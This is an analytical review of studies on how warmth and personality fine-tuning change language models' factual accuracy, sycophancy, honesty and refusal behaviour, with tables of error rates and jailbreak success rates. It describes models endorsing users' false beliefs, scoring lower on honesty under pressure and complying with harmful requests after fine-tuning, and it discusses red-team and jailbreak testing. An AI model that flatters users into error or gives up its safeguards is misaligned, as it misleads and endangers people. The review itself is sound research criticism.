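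Warm models sometimes supported a falsehood without quite asserting it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation (5.2 in the preprint) and 4.9 on TriviaQA. These are averages over five models that responded very differently. The preprint's results for plain questions, averaged over the four tests, were:

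| Model | Errors, original (%) | Errors, warm (%) | Increase (points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.3 | 29.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Llama-70B | 21.5 | 26.3 | 4.8 | 22% |
| Qwen-32B | 17.3 | 27.0 | 9.7 | 56% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0 | 32.1 | 15.1 | 89% |

The relative increase is the rise in a model's error rate divided by its original error rate. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 8.15% to 12.24%, an increase of 4.09 points, or about 50% of the original rate. Llama-70B's rose by slightly more points, but its relative increase was less than half as large because it made more errors to begin with. The *Nature* paper reports an average relative increase of 60% across the tests. The disinformation test raises that average because the original models made so few errors on it.

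### How an average of 7.4 points became "10 to 30"

According to the abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals. The average increase falls outside that range on all four tests and for four of the five models in the table above.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question in 18 forms. In some, for example, the user expressed sadness or said that the answer mattered a great deal, and each version came with and without a false belief. Warmth training raised the error rate by at least 10 percentage points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and question form. Nearly all of these involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when the user expressed sadness and also stated a false belief. GPT-4o's increases ranged from roughly 2 to 8 points.

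The average of 7.4 comes from a regression on the plain questions, adjusted for test and model. A simple average of the four tests gives 6.8. The regression's figure is higher partly because it gives equal weight to each answer rather than each test, so the short disinformation test counts for less.

In the Oxford press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentage points with percentages. In its worst case, Qwen-32B fell from 76.8% correct to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% of its original accuracy. Its error rate more than doubled.

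### Sad users and users who are wrong

People often tell companion chatbots how they feel, so Ibrahim and colleagues added short personal statements to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, for example by saying that nothing seems to be going right lately, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

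In another version, the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

The 11 points overstate how much warmth increased sycophancy. In the same regression, the warm models' error rate was also 7.6 points higher when users stated no belief, so only the remaining 3.4 points reflect a greater tendency to follow the user's mistake. The claim that warm models are "about 40% more likely" to reinforce false beliefs has the same problem. It appears to be based on total error rates on questions where the user stated a false belief, which include answers that would have been wrong whatever the user believed. In the preprint's tables, those rates average about 24% for the original models and 35% for the warm ones.

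Both effects vary from model to model in the preprint's results. The first two columns of numbers give the increase in errors, in percentage points, that warmth training caused. The last two give the increase that a user's false belief caused in each version of the model.

| Model | Warmth effect, plain question | Warmth effect, sad user | False-belief effect, original | False-belief effect, warm |
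|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 5.6 |

Sadness greatly widened the gap in both Llama models and in Qwen-32B, but not in Mistral-Small or GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models. The average of 11.9 points obscures this difference between models.

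The effect on sycophancy also varied by model. A user's false belief misled the warm versions of Llama-8B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o about twice as often as it misled the originals. It misled the warm Llama-70B and Mistral-Small no more often than their originals. Differences of a point or two could easily be noise, but Mistral-Small clearly became much less accurate without becoming more sycophantic by this measure. So factual errors and sycophancy can increase separately, even under the same training.

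### What the controls rule out

Warmth training mostly didn't lower the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which test general knowledge and arithmetic. Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain factual questions, scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after training. Llama-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%, but it lost almost no accuracy on plain factual questions. GPT-4o's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, a small drop but larger than sampling error. No model's GSM8K score moved by more than 2.7 points. General damage to the models should have lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores along with factual accuracy, so it can't explain this pattern. However, MMLU only requires a model to pick an option, so a warm model could still pick the right one but fail to state the answer plainly in a conversation.

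Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench, the set of plainly harmful requests, to test another possible explanation, that fine-tuning had weakened the models' safeguards and made them more likely to repeat conspiracy theories. No model's refusal rate changed by more than 2 points, which rules out a broad collapse of refusals on direct requests. However, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports weaker refusals in some warmth-trained models.

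Response length explains very little of warmth's effect on errors. The warm models' replies were 143 characters shorter on average, and the error rate was 0.32 points lower for each additional 100 characters, so the difference in length would account for less than half a point. Adding length to the regression reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

To test the most serious alternative explanation, that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have lowered accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. On plain questions, Qwen-32B answered 82.6% correctly before training, 81.4% after cold training and 73.0% after warmth training. For Llama-70B the figures were about 78%, 85% and 74%. Across all question forms, the effect of cold training on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made fewer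 errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

The warm and cold versions of each open model used the same conversations and training settings, so neither the conversations nor the settings can explain the difference between the versions. The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o because its cold version had a lower learning rate and may have changed less as a result.

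The cold replies were also concise and direct rather than neutral, and that style seems to have helped Llama-70B. The model lost about 5 points from warmth training and gained about 7 from cold training, which together make up the 12-point gap between its warm and cold versions.

The last control made the models warmer with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, instead of changing their weights. Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions fell by 4.1 points, compared with 9.7 after warmth training. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points, though it fell in a few other conditions, such as when a sad or angry user stated a false belief. Prompting a model to be warm can therefore reduce its accuracy, but does not do so reliably.

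### Did the rewriting change more than the tone?

GPT-4o may have changed the content of some replies when it made them friendlier. It might have dropped a correction or a warning about side effects, for example. A model trained on such replies would learn to omit information, and warmth itself would not be the cause.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set could still have lost some of their content. Cheung and Yang used GPT-4o for a similar task, rewriting the users' messages as well as the replies, and judged that 95 of 100 examples kept their content.

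Facts lost when the training replies were rewritten to be warmer are unlikely to be the main cause of the warm models' lower accuracy. According to the preprint's appendix, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any fact lost in the first rewriting should also be missing from the cold data. Yet the cold models did not become less accurate.

The rewriting could also have done harm by adding validation and reassurance, which the warm instructions asked for and the cold ones removed. Validating a user's feelings is different from validating their claims, but a model may not learn the distinction from 3,667 examples. If this is what happened, the harm comes from one part of the warm style, which a developer could try to leave out.

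A reply can be warm without endorsing the user's view. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, includes 50 pairs of replies that share a sympathetic opening and reasoning. One reply in each pair reaches the warranted conclusion, while the other sides with the user regardless. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but did not test whether this would preserve accuracy.

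The researchers offer two explanations for the trade-off. People often soften the truth to be kind, so warmth and inaccuracy may already go together in the text that models learn from. Human raters may also have rewarded warm answers over correct ones in earlier training. Either could make a model less accurate when further training makes it warmer, but the experiments do not test these explanations.

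### Could the scoring have created the effect?

GPT-4o rewrote the training data, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. Two of the researchers checked its grading on 235 answers. They agreed with each other 95.7% of the time, and GPT-4o's grades matched one researcher's 90.2% of the time and the other's 86.0%.

A grader that is wrong on 10% to 14% of answers sounds too crude to detect a 7-point effect. But random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If the grader misjudges a share m of all answers, whatever their tone and whether or not they are right, then

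observed gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap

With m = 0.12, the observed gap is about three quarters of the true one. GPT-4o could create a false gap only by grading warm answers more harshly than others. The grading instructions make this less likely because they required it to accept an answer if any part matched the correct one. Reporting GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters separately for warm and original models would settle whether this happened.

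A smaller concern is that Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates for every test except disinformation. The original Llama-70B declined about 4.5% of the medical questions, and the warm version declined only 0.4%. If the warm model wrongly answered questions that the original had declined, its error rate would rise without any loss of knowledge. This could add at most about 4 points to the medical result for Llama-70B, and slightly more for Llama-8B. It can't explain the losses in Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small, whose warm versions refused slightly more often than the originals.

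### The same conversations without the warmth

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published the main challenge to the Oxford conclusion, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that much of the damage comes from training on ShareGPT at all, whatever the tone of the replies. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size, with 15,870 conversations. Then they trained three models, each with 8 billion weights, on ChatGPT's original replies (the "no-tone" version) and separately on a warm rewrite of them. The table shows the change in accuracy from before to after this training, in percentage points, on the three factual tests both teams used.

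| Model | Training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No-tone | −9 | −2 | −2 | −4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | No-tone | −9 | −5 | −3 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | No-tone | −3 | −14 | −10 | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 | −5.3 |

Over the three models, the no-tone versions lost 6.3 points on average and the warm versions lost 5.9. The warm version lost slightly more than the no-tone version in two models and less in the third. If Shi and colleagues had tested only the warm versions, they would have found a drop similar to the one in the Oxford study and could have attributed all of it to warmth.

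This seems to contradict the cold control, which showed that training on ShareGPT conversations need not lower accuracy. The results probably differ because the two controls used different replies. GPT-4o wrote the cold replies in the Oxford study, while ChatGPT wrote the no-tone replies in 2023 or earlier. Learning to imitate an older, weaker model may make a newer one less accurate, whatever the tone. The no-tone and warm data of Shi and colleagues therefore differ in more than tone, because the warm replies had been rewritten, which may also have improved them. Any gain in accuracy from the rewriting could have hidden a loss from warmth.

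Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily. Each processed about five times as many conversations as the Oxford models did, at twice the learning rate the Oxford team used for its open models. Heavier training can cause more general damage, which could hide an effect of tone. The smallest Oxford model, Llama-8B, also showed almost no effect of warmth on plain questions, so a null result in models of that size is not very surprising. Training copies of one model separately on original, neutrally rewritten, warm and cold replies, with the same settings, would resolve most of the disagreement.

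Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, many of them from the training portions of the same tests. One version used warm replies throughout. The other, called adaptive, used direct replies for mathematics, firm ones when the user was mistaken and warm ones for emotional support. Neither version lost more than 5 points on any of the three factual tests. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that a mismatch between training and test material causes most of the damage. But practice on similar questions could also have offset a loss from warmth, and this experiment did not include a no-tone version for comparison.

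One result suggests that warmth can make models less honest. On MASK, which Shi and colleagues scored for honesty under pressure, the warm versions scored lower than the adaptive ones in all three models, at 27% against 42% for Llama, 22% against 51% for Qwen and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek. With 125 questions, the differences for Llama and Qwen are too large to be sampling error. Both versions had answered the same prompts in training, so the style of the replies caused the gap. The paper's title is hard to reconcile with this result, unless it is read as defending empathy only where empathy is appropriate.

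The study provides little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. Its sycophancy test measures how often a model picks the answer that matches the user's view on opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research. Models without warmth training already did so 93% to 97% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. Many of the questions also have no correct answer, so agreeing with the user isn't necessarily an error.

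Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions and gave them to the Llama and DeepSeek models from the second experiment. On TriviaQA, the emotional sentences lowered the warm Llama's score by 5 points and the original Llama's by 4. They lowered the warm DeepSeek's score by 1 point and the original's by 4. Warmth training did not make these models noticeably more sensitive to emotion. However, these figures are averages over four emotions, so they could hide an effect of sadness, the only emotion for which the Oxford study found a significant effect.

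### Warmth, empathy and agreeableness

Shi and colleagues also question whether SocioT Warmth measures empathy. They asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question, then checked whether automatic measures ranked the replies in the same order. GPT-4o matched the human order 78% of the time and SocioT Warmth 31%, which is worse than guessing. SocioT Warmth scores text on whether a friend or a stranger would say it, so it may respond more to informality than to care.

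The criticism is more about what to call the trait than about whether accuracy fell. The Oxford team's own human raters found the trained models warmer, but this warmth includes friendliness and closeness as well as empathy. The results may therefore not apply to a model that is empathetic but formal.

The warmth-training results also do not transfer directly to agreeableness. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) measured agreeableness with a questionnaire covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The warm rewriting mainly targeted sympathy and added a casual manner, which is not part of agreeableness. BIG5-CHAT and the Handa comparison did train models to be agreeable, but neither measured sycophancy.

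Shah and colleagues tested this more directly, although they used prompts instead of training. They gave 13 small open models 275 personas and asked them to respond to users' opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation was negative in the largest model, which has 20 billion weights. Most models agreed less often when playing a persona than when answering as an ordinary assistant. Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest correlation between agreeableness and agreement, at 0.87, but it agreed 36% of the time with no persona and 5% on average with one. A trait can therefore predict which personas are most sycophantic, even in a model that becomes less sycophantic when given a persona.

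*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false claim and flattering the user, depend on patterns inside models that researchers can change separately. The Oxford result on false beliefs therefore doesn't show whether warm models flatter users more.

Broader measures can also count good manners as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), scores for "social sycophancy", which count validation and positive language, correlated at 0.64 with receptiveness, or open engagement with another person's view. The correlation held even among replies that told the user they were in the wrong. A warm model would look sycophantic by such a measure because of its tone alone. The main Oxford test avoids this problem because its questions have known answers. But the problem may affect a smaller result in the *Nature* paper, early evidence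 that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

### Other training methods and newer models

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and is trained to favor those that score well. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy, as judged by another model. Its empathy score on counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Accuracy on TriviaQA and honesty on MASK each fell by 6 points, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores did not change. They did only one training run and did not train a comparison model for something other than empathy, so the experiment can't show that training for empathy caused the losses.

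The newest warmth-trained models in these studies are from 2025 and include Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o is the strongest model with results for warm, cold and original versions. Its errors on plain questions rose by half after warmth training, but the increase was no larger when users expressed sadness. This gives more reason to expect a general loss of accuracy in a stronger model than a particular weakness with sad users.

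## Refusal and jailbreak tests on personality-trained models

Most personality studies that test refusals have no control model given the same training without the trait, so they can't separate the trait's effect from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Cheung and Yang concluded in June 2026 that warmth training weakens refusals, and that developers can avoid this by training on conversations in which the assistant stays warm toward a disagreeable user. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. When they trained four models on warm replies to ShareGPT conversations, the source the Oxford team had used, two refused fewer direct harmful requests than before and two refused more.

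### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Both models became more harmful, though less so than after training on examples chosen to remove their safeguards.

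The researchers suggest two possible reasons. A model may forget its earlier safety training as its weights change, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training only on helpful answers makes the model less harmless. Both reasons could apply to personality data. The small talk in BIG5-CHAT, for example, gives a model no examples of refusing, whereas the Oxford warmth data included refusals.

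### Does the training objective matter?

Personality researchers mostly use SFT or DPO, and the choice might affect how much safety a model loses. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives, which differ in the quantity that training minimizes or in how it presents the examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same adapter settings for each objective, using questions about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, but no personality data.

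Besides SFT and DPO, they tested odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They write it as

L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ log σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected))

where λ sets the weight of the preference term. KL-regularized training instead penalizes the model for moving away from the original's output probabilities. Conditional training marks each prompt with a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe". Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behavior to some training prompts, in the hope that the model will link the behavior to the request and not show it otherwise.

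The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over five kinds of jailbreak and several lengths of training. A classifier judged the answers.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularized | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
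| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

Only the mathematics column shows differences larger than the margins of error (1.0 to 1.9 points). Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the training objectives perform alike after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens and separate at 200,000 to 400,000, with SFT and DPO becoming vulnerable fastest. Averaging over all training lengths would make this pattern harder to see, but it doesn't explain why KL-regularized training, which they describe as limiting vulnerability, has the highest average on mathematics.

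ORPO's low attack success rate may also be partly due to its data. The rejected examples for ORPO and DPO included unsafe answers, so those models had some safety training that the SFT model lacked. ORPO also lowered accuracy. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the GSM8K problems, while the inoculation model had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

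If these differences are real, personality training is long enough for them to matter. Ibrahim and colleagues made two passes through 3,667 replies, or about 730,000 tokens if each reply averages 100 tokens.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that long SFT runs on mathematics made the model agree more with statements expressing narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. ORPO and KL-regularized training produced no measurable change. A control model trained on neutral text may therefore not keep the original model's personality, so researchers should measure its traits as well as its refusals.

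### Models trained to Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into 16 types using four pairs of opposites: extraversion and introversion, sensing (attention to concrete detail) and intuition, thinking and feeling, and judging (a preference for order) and perceiving. In *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models that an earlier project had trained to match these types with SFT and DPO. Sixteen were English models built on Llama-2-7B, and sixteen were Chinese models built on Baichuan-7B-Chat.

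Zhang and colleagues gave each model the questionnaire 30 times with the options in random order. For each pair of opposites, they compared the models that scored clearly toward one end with those that scored toward the other. They tried three jailbreak methods on the English models, and the extraverted, intuitive and feeling ones were easier to jailbreak.

For extraversion, attack success rose by 1.46%, 10.47% and 15.9% across the three methods, probably in percentage points. The researchers note that stronger attacks showed larger increases. But each increase is roughly a fifth of the method's success rate against the standard Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is 6%, 61% and 80% respectively. Because the weakest method rarely succeeds against the standard model, it was unlikely to show a large increase.

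The same models also took tests of toxicity (producing hateful text about social groups), privacy (judging whether sharing information would be a violation) and fairness (avoiding stereotypes). The results don't point to one safe personality:

| Trait, compared with its opposite | Toxicity | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Sensing | Worse | Better | Better |
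| Feeling | Better | Better in English, worse in Chinese | Better in English, worse in Chinese |
| Perceiving | No clear change | Worse in English, better in Chinese | Better |

Extraverted models were easier to jailbreak than introverted ones, but they were also less toxic and fairer. Three of the twelve results reversed between the English and Chinese models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that culture and language may explain this, but the two sets also started from different models.

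All 16 models in a set start from the same model, so differences in architecture can't explain why some are easier to jailbreak than others. A correlation across them can show which training sets go with weaker refusals, but not that the trait is the cause, because the examples for an extraverted model may also differ in length, subject or how often the reply goes along with a request. No model was trained on neutral examples. Each comparison also covers at most 16 models, few of which scored as introverted, so one or two unusual models could produce a sizeable gap.

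To test for more than correlation, Zhang and colleagues used activation steering to shift one trait in each of three models. Shifting one model from judging to perceiving improved its privacy score by about 43% and its fairness score by about 10%, in relative terms. But shifting a different trait in each of the other two models had the same pattern of effects, with better privacy and fairness and worse toxicity, so steering might do this whichever trait it targets. Adding a random vector of the same size would have tested this.

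The researchers also gave the questionnaire to 11 open models before and after their developers' alignment training, which includes teaching them to refuse. Eight became more extraverted. If extraversion itself weakened refusals, one would expect the opposite, though eight out of 11 could easily be chance.

### Disagreeable users and a warm assistant

Zhang and colleagues point out that the feeling trait overlaps with agreeableness, which might make a model more accommodating. Cheung and Yang also started from agreeableness, but they changed the user in the training conversations, making the user blunt, skeptical and resistant to social pressure. The assistant stays warm and tries to calm things down, so the trained model is not disagreeable, unlike the low-agreeableness models in BIG5-CHAT.

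They chose this trait in a pilot. They sorted PersonaFuse, an existing collection of conversations, into ten groups, one high and one low for each Big Five trait, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each group. The model trained on the low-agreeableness group had the lowest attack success rate. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and SmolLM3-3B.

Two tests measured safety. The first has 300 direct harmful requests in ten categories, built in the same way as the set from Qi and colleagues. Cheung and Yang call its result "jailbreak success", although the requests are undisguised. The second is a red-team test, designed to find weaknesses, with 100 plain requests and 165 that use some kind of attack. In both tests, an answer without a recognized refusal phrase counts as a success for the attacker.

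The first experiment compared four training sets of 1,431 examples each. The table shows the attack success rate on direct requests, in percent.

| Training set | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| ESConv (emotional support) | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
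| Lahnala-style (empathy) | 78.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| PersonaFuse, disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

Training on EmpatheticDialogues raised Qwen's rate from 40% to 75%, while training on conversations with disagreeable users brought it to 36%. With 300 requests, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4 points. The disagreeable-user data therefore had little effect on Qwen and SmolLM, but it clearly improved Mistral and Llama. ESConv improved Mistral just as much, though its conversations were not selected for disagreeable users.

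On the red-team test, fine-tuning on the disagreeable-user data lowered the rate by 11 to 12 points in Qwen and Mistral, 9 in Llama and a negligible 1.5 in SmolLM. Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues raised the rate in three models and left Llama's unchanged.

This experiment shows that some empathetic data can seriously weaken refusals and that other data need not. It doesn't show that the user's personality causes the difference, because the four datasets come from different sources. EmpatheticDialogues consists of conversations between people, with no AI assistant. A model trained on it might stop refusing because it learns to reply like a sympathetic acquaintance, regardless of how agreeable the other speaker is.

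The Lahnala-style set's poor result is not a fair test of the full method it follows, a 2022 method for choosing empathetic text that reduces toxic output. Cheung and Yang left out the method's toxicity scoring so that no set would have a safety advantage.

### Separating the user's tone from the assistant's

The second experiment took all its conversations from ShareGPT and varied only how GPT-4o rewrote them. In the warm version, GPT-4o used the Oxford team's instructions to make the assistant's replies warmer and left the user's messages unchanged. In the user-only version, it made the user disagreeable and left the replies unchanged. In the paired version, it made the user disagreeable and wrote warm, calming replies. The table again gives the attack success rate on direct requests.

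| Training set | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.3 | 60.7 | 38.0 | 95.7 |
| Warm | 49.0 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| User-only | 35.7 | 32.3 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| Paired | 41.3 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 27.7 |

Warmth training raised the compliance rate by 9 percentage points in Qwen and 14 in SmolLM, but lowered it by 25 in Mistral and 39 in Llama. The average across the four models fell from 58.7% to 48.3%. Without Llama, which rarely refused before the training, the average barely changed, from 46.3% to 45.6%. These figures do not support a general claim that warmth training weakens refusals.

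The user-only and paired versions have the same user messages, so any difference between them comes from the assistant's replies. Adding the warm, calming replies raised SmolLM's rate from 18.0% to 42.3%. The rate changed by 5 or 6 points in the other three models, rising in two and falling in one, which is within the range expected by chance. On the GPT-2 measure of warmth that the Oxford team used, all four paired models were warmer than the originals. Two of the user-only models were less warm than the originals, and the other two were slightly warmer.

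The warm and paired versions differ in both the user's tone and the instructions for writing the replies, so comparing them is less informative than it looks. For the paired version, Cheung and Yang told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid agreeing with unsafe framing, but they gave neither instruction for the warm version. They present the method as needing no safety supervision, but the replies were written by a model that was already trained to refuse harmful requests and was instructed to do so.

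The experiment also lacks a fourth dataset of unaltered conversations, which would show how much the disagreeable user adds to the effect of ChatGPT's original replies. The user-only data keeps those replies, including any refusals in their standard wording, and they alone might have lowered the attack success rate. Shi and colleagues found that training on unaltered ShareGPT replies lowered factual accuracy, which is another reason to include this dataset.

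On the red-team test, where a lower rate is better, warmth training cut Qwen's rate from 78.5% to 32.1%, although it raised the model's rate on direct requests. The paired version's rate was 37.7%, worse than the warm version's, although the paper's text reports improvement on both tests in all four models. Warmth training made SmolLM worse by 9 points on the red-team test, made Llama better by 6 and left Mistral unchanged.

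### Mental-health conversations

For the third experiment, Cheung and Yang made warm and paired versions of 1,000 examples from MentalChat-16K, a set of mental-health support conversations.

| Model | Direct requests: original / warm / paired (%) | Red-team test: original / warm / paired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0 / 74.0 / 66.0 | 78.5 / 86.4 / 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3 / 61.0 / 52.7 | 78.1 / 87.2 / 77.7 |
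| SmolLM3-3B | 39.3 / 25.0 / 8.0 | 67.2 / 61.9 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3 / 60.7 / 34.0 | 87.9 / 83.4 / 76.2 |

The paired version did better than the warm version in every comparison, which is the best evidence for the method. However, Qwen still answered more of the direct requests after paired training than before any training.

Warmth training again had mixed effects, which differed from those in the second experiment. SmolLM refused fewer direct requests after training on warm ShareGPT replies but more after training on warm mental-health replies. Mistral refused more after the ShareGPT training but not after the mental-health training. Only Qwen refused fewer direct requests after both. The underlying conversations seem to affect refusals at least as much as the warm style does.

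### How far to trust these refusal scores

Cheung and Yang scored answers to direct requests by searching for about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This method is a poor fit for a study of tone. A warm model may decline gently without using any of the phrases, and the test would count that as a harmful answer, making warmth look more dangerous than it is. Or the model may begin with "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then give the harmful information, which the test would count as a refusal, making warmth look safer than it is. Cheung and Yang report checking a sample of the rewritten training examples by hand, but not the refusal scores.

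Another concern is that the untouched models' scores changed between experiments without explanation. The original Qwen scored 40.0%, 40.3% and 51.0% in the three experiments, although the researchers describe a single test and decoding with no randomness. That 11-point difference is larger than the 9-point rise that warmth training caused in Qwen in the second experiment. On the red-team test, the original Llama scored 97.0% in the first experiment and 87.9% in the others.

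Llama shows some of the largest improvements in Cheung and Yang's paper, but its results need to be considered separately. The original model answered 94% to 96% of the direct requests, so its refusal rate could hardly fall, and almost any training that included some refusals would raise it. Cheung and Yang attribute the high answer rate to minimal safety training. They may have used the base version, since they add "Instruct" to the names of Qwen and Mistral but not to Llama's.

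The trait selection also favors Llama. Cheung and Yang picked low agreeableness because it did best on Llama with the direct-request test, then reused that model and test in the main experiments. The best of ten groups will usually look better in the trial used to select it than in later ones. Cheung and Yang acknowledge this and rely on the three other models as evidence that the result generalizes.

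Few of the differences in those models are statistically significant. Cheung and Yang compared the paired and warm versions 16 times, using four models and two tests in each of two experiments. Because they made four comparisons for each test in each experiment, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Eight comparisons were significant at that threshold, three of them on Llama. In the ShareGPT experiment, the only significant difference outside Llama was for SmolLM on the red-team test. None of the 16 comparisons tests whether warmth training made a model worse than the original.

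The calculation also treats the test questions as the only source of random variation. The paper lists three random seeds for training but doesn't show how much the results varied between them. Its breakdown by type of harm is labeled as covering Llama in the ShareGPT experiment, but the averages match Llama's scores in the first experiment, with EmpatheticDialogues in place of the warm version.

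A low attack success rate can mean that a model has become less useful. In a sample five-turn conversation, the paired model answered every question with nearly the same introduction to the topic, even the harmless early ones. Cheung and Yang count this as a successful defense because the model never gave the harmful material. They tested general knowledge and found that the paired models lost 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU. They did not measure how often the models failed to help with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

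### Why the Oxford study found no change

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training changed no model's refusal rate on AdvBench by more than 2 points. This conflicts with Cheung and Yang's results, but less than their abstract suggests, since half of Cheung and Yang's models refused direct requests more often after training on warm ShareGPT replies. The drop in refusals in Qwen and SmolLM still needs explaining, and the studies differ in several ways that could matter.

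| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Cheung and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open models of 8 to 70 billion weights, and GPT-4o | Four open models of 3 to 8 billion weights |
| Passes through the data | 2 | Up to 5 |
| Learning rate (open models) | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Adapter rank (open models) | 8 | 32 |
| Test | AdvBench | 300 direct requests and 265 red-team prompts |
| Scoring | GPT-4o as judge | Refusal phrases |

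Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The smallest Oxford model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is as large as any that Cheung and Yang used, and its refusals held up. However, it started with working refusals, unlike the Llama in the later study.

Training intensity is a more plausible explanation. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times higher, larger adapters and up to two and a half times as many passes. Each of these lets the model move further from the original, and Vennemeyer and colleagues report that SFT models become easier to jailbreak as training goes on. Heavy training could therefore weaken refusals whatever the tone of the replies. A control model trained on cold replies at the same settings would test this, but Cheung and Yang did not train one.

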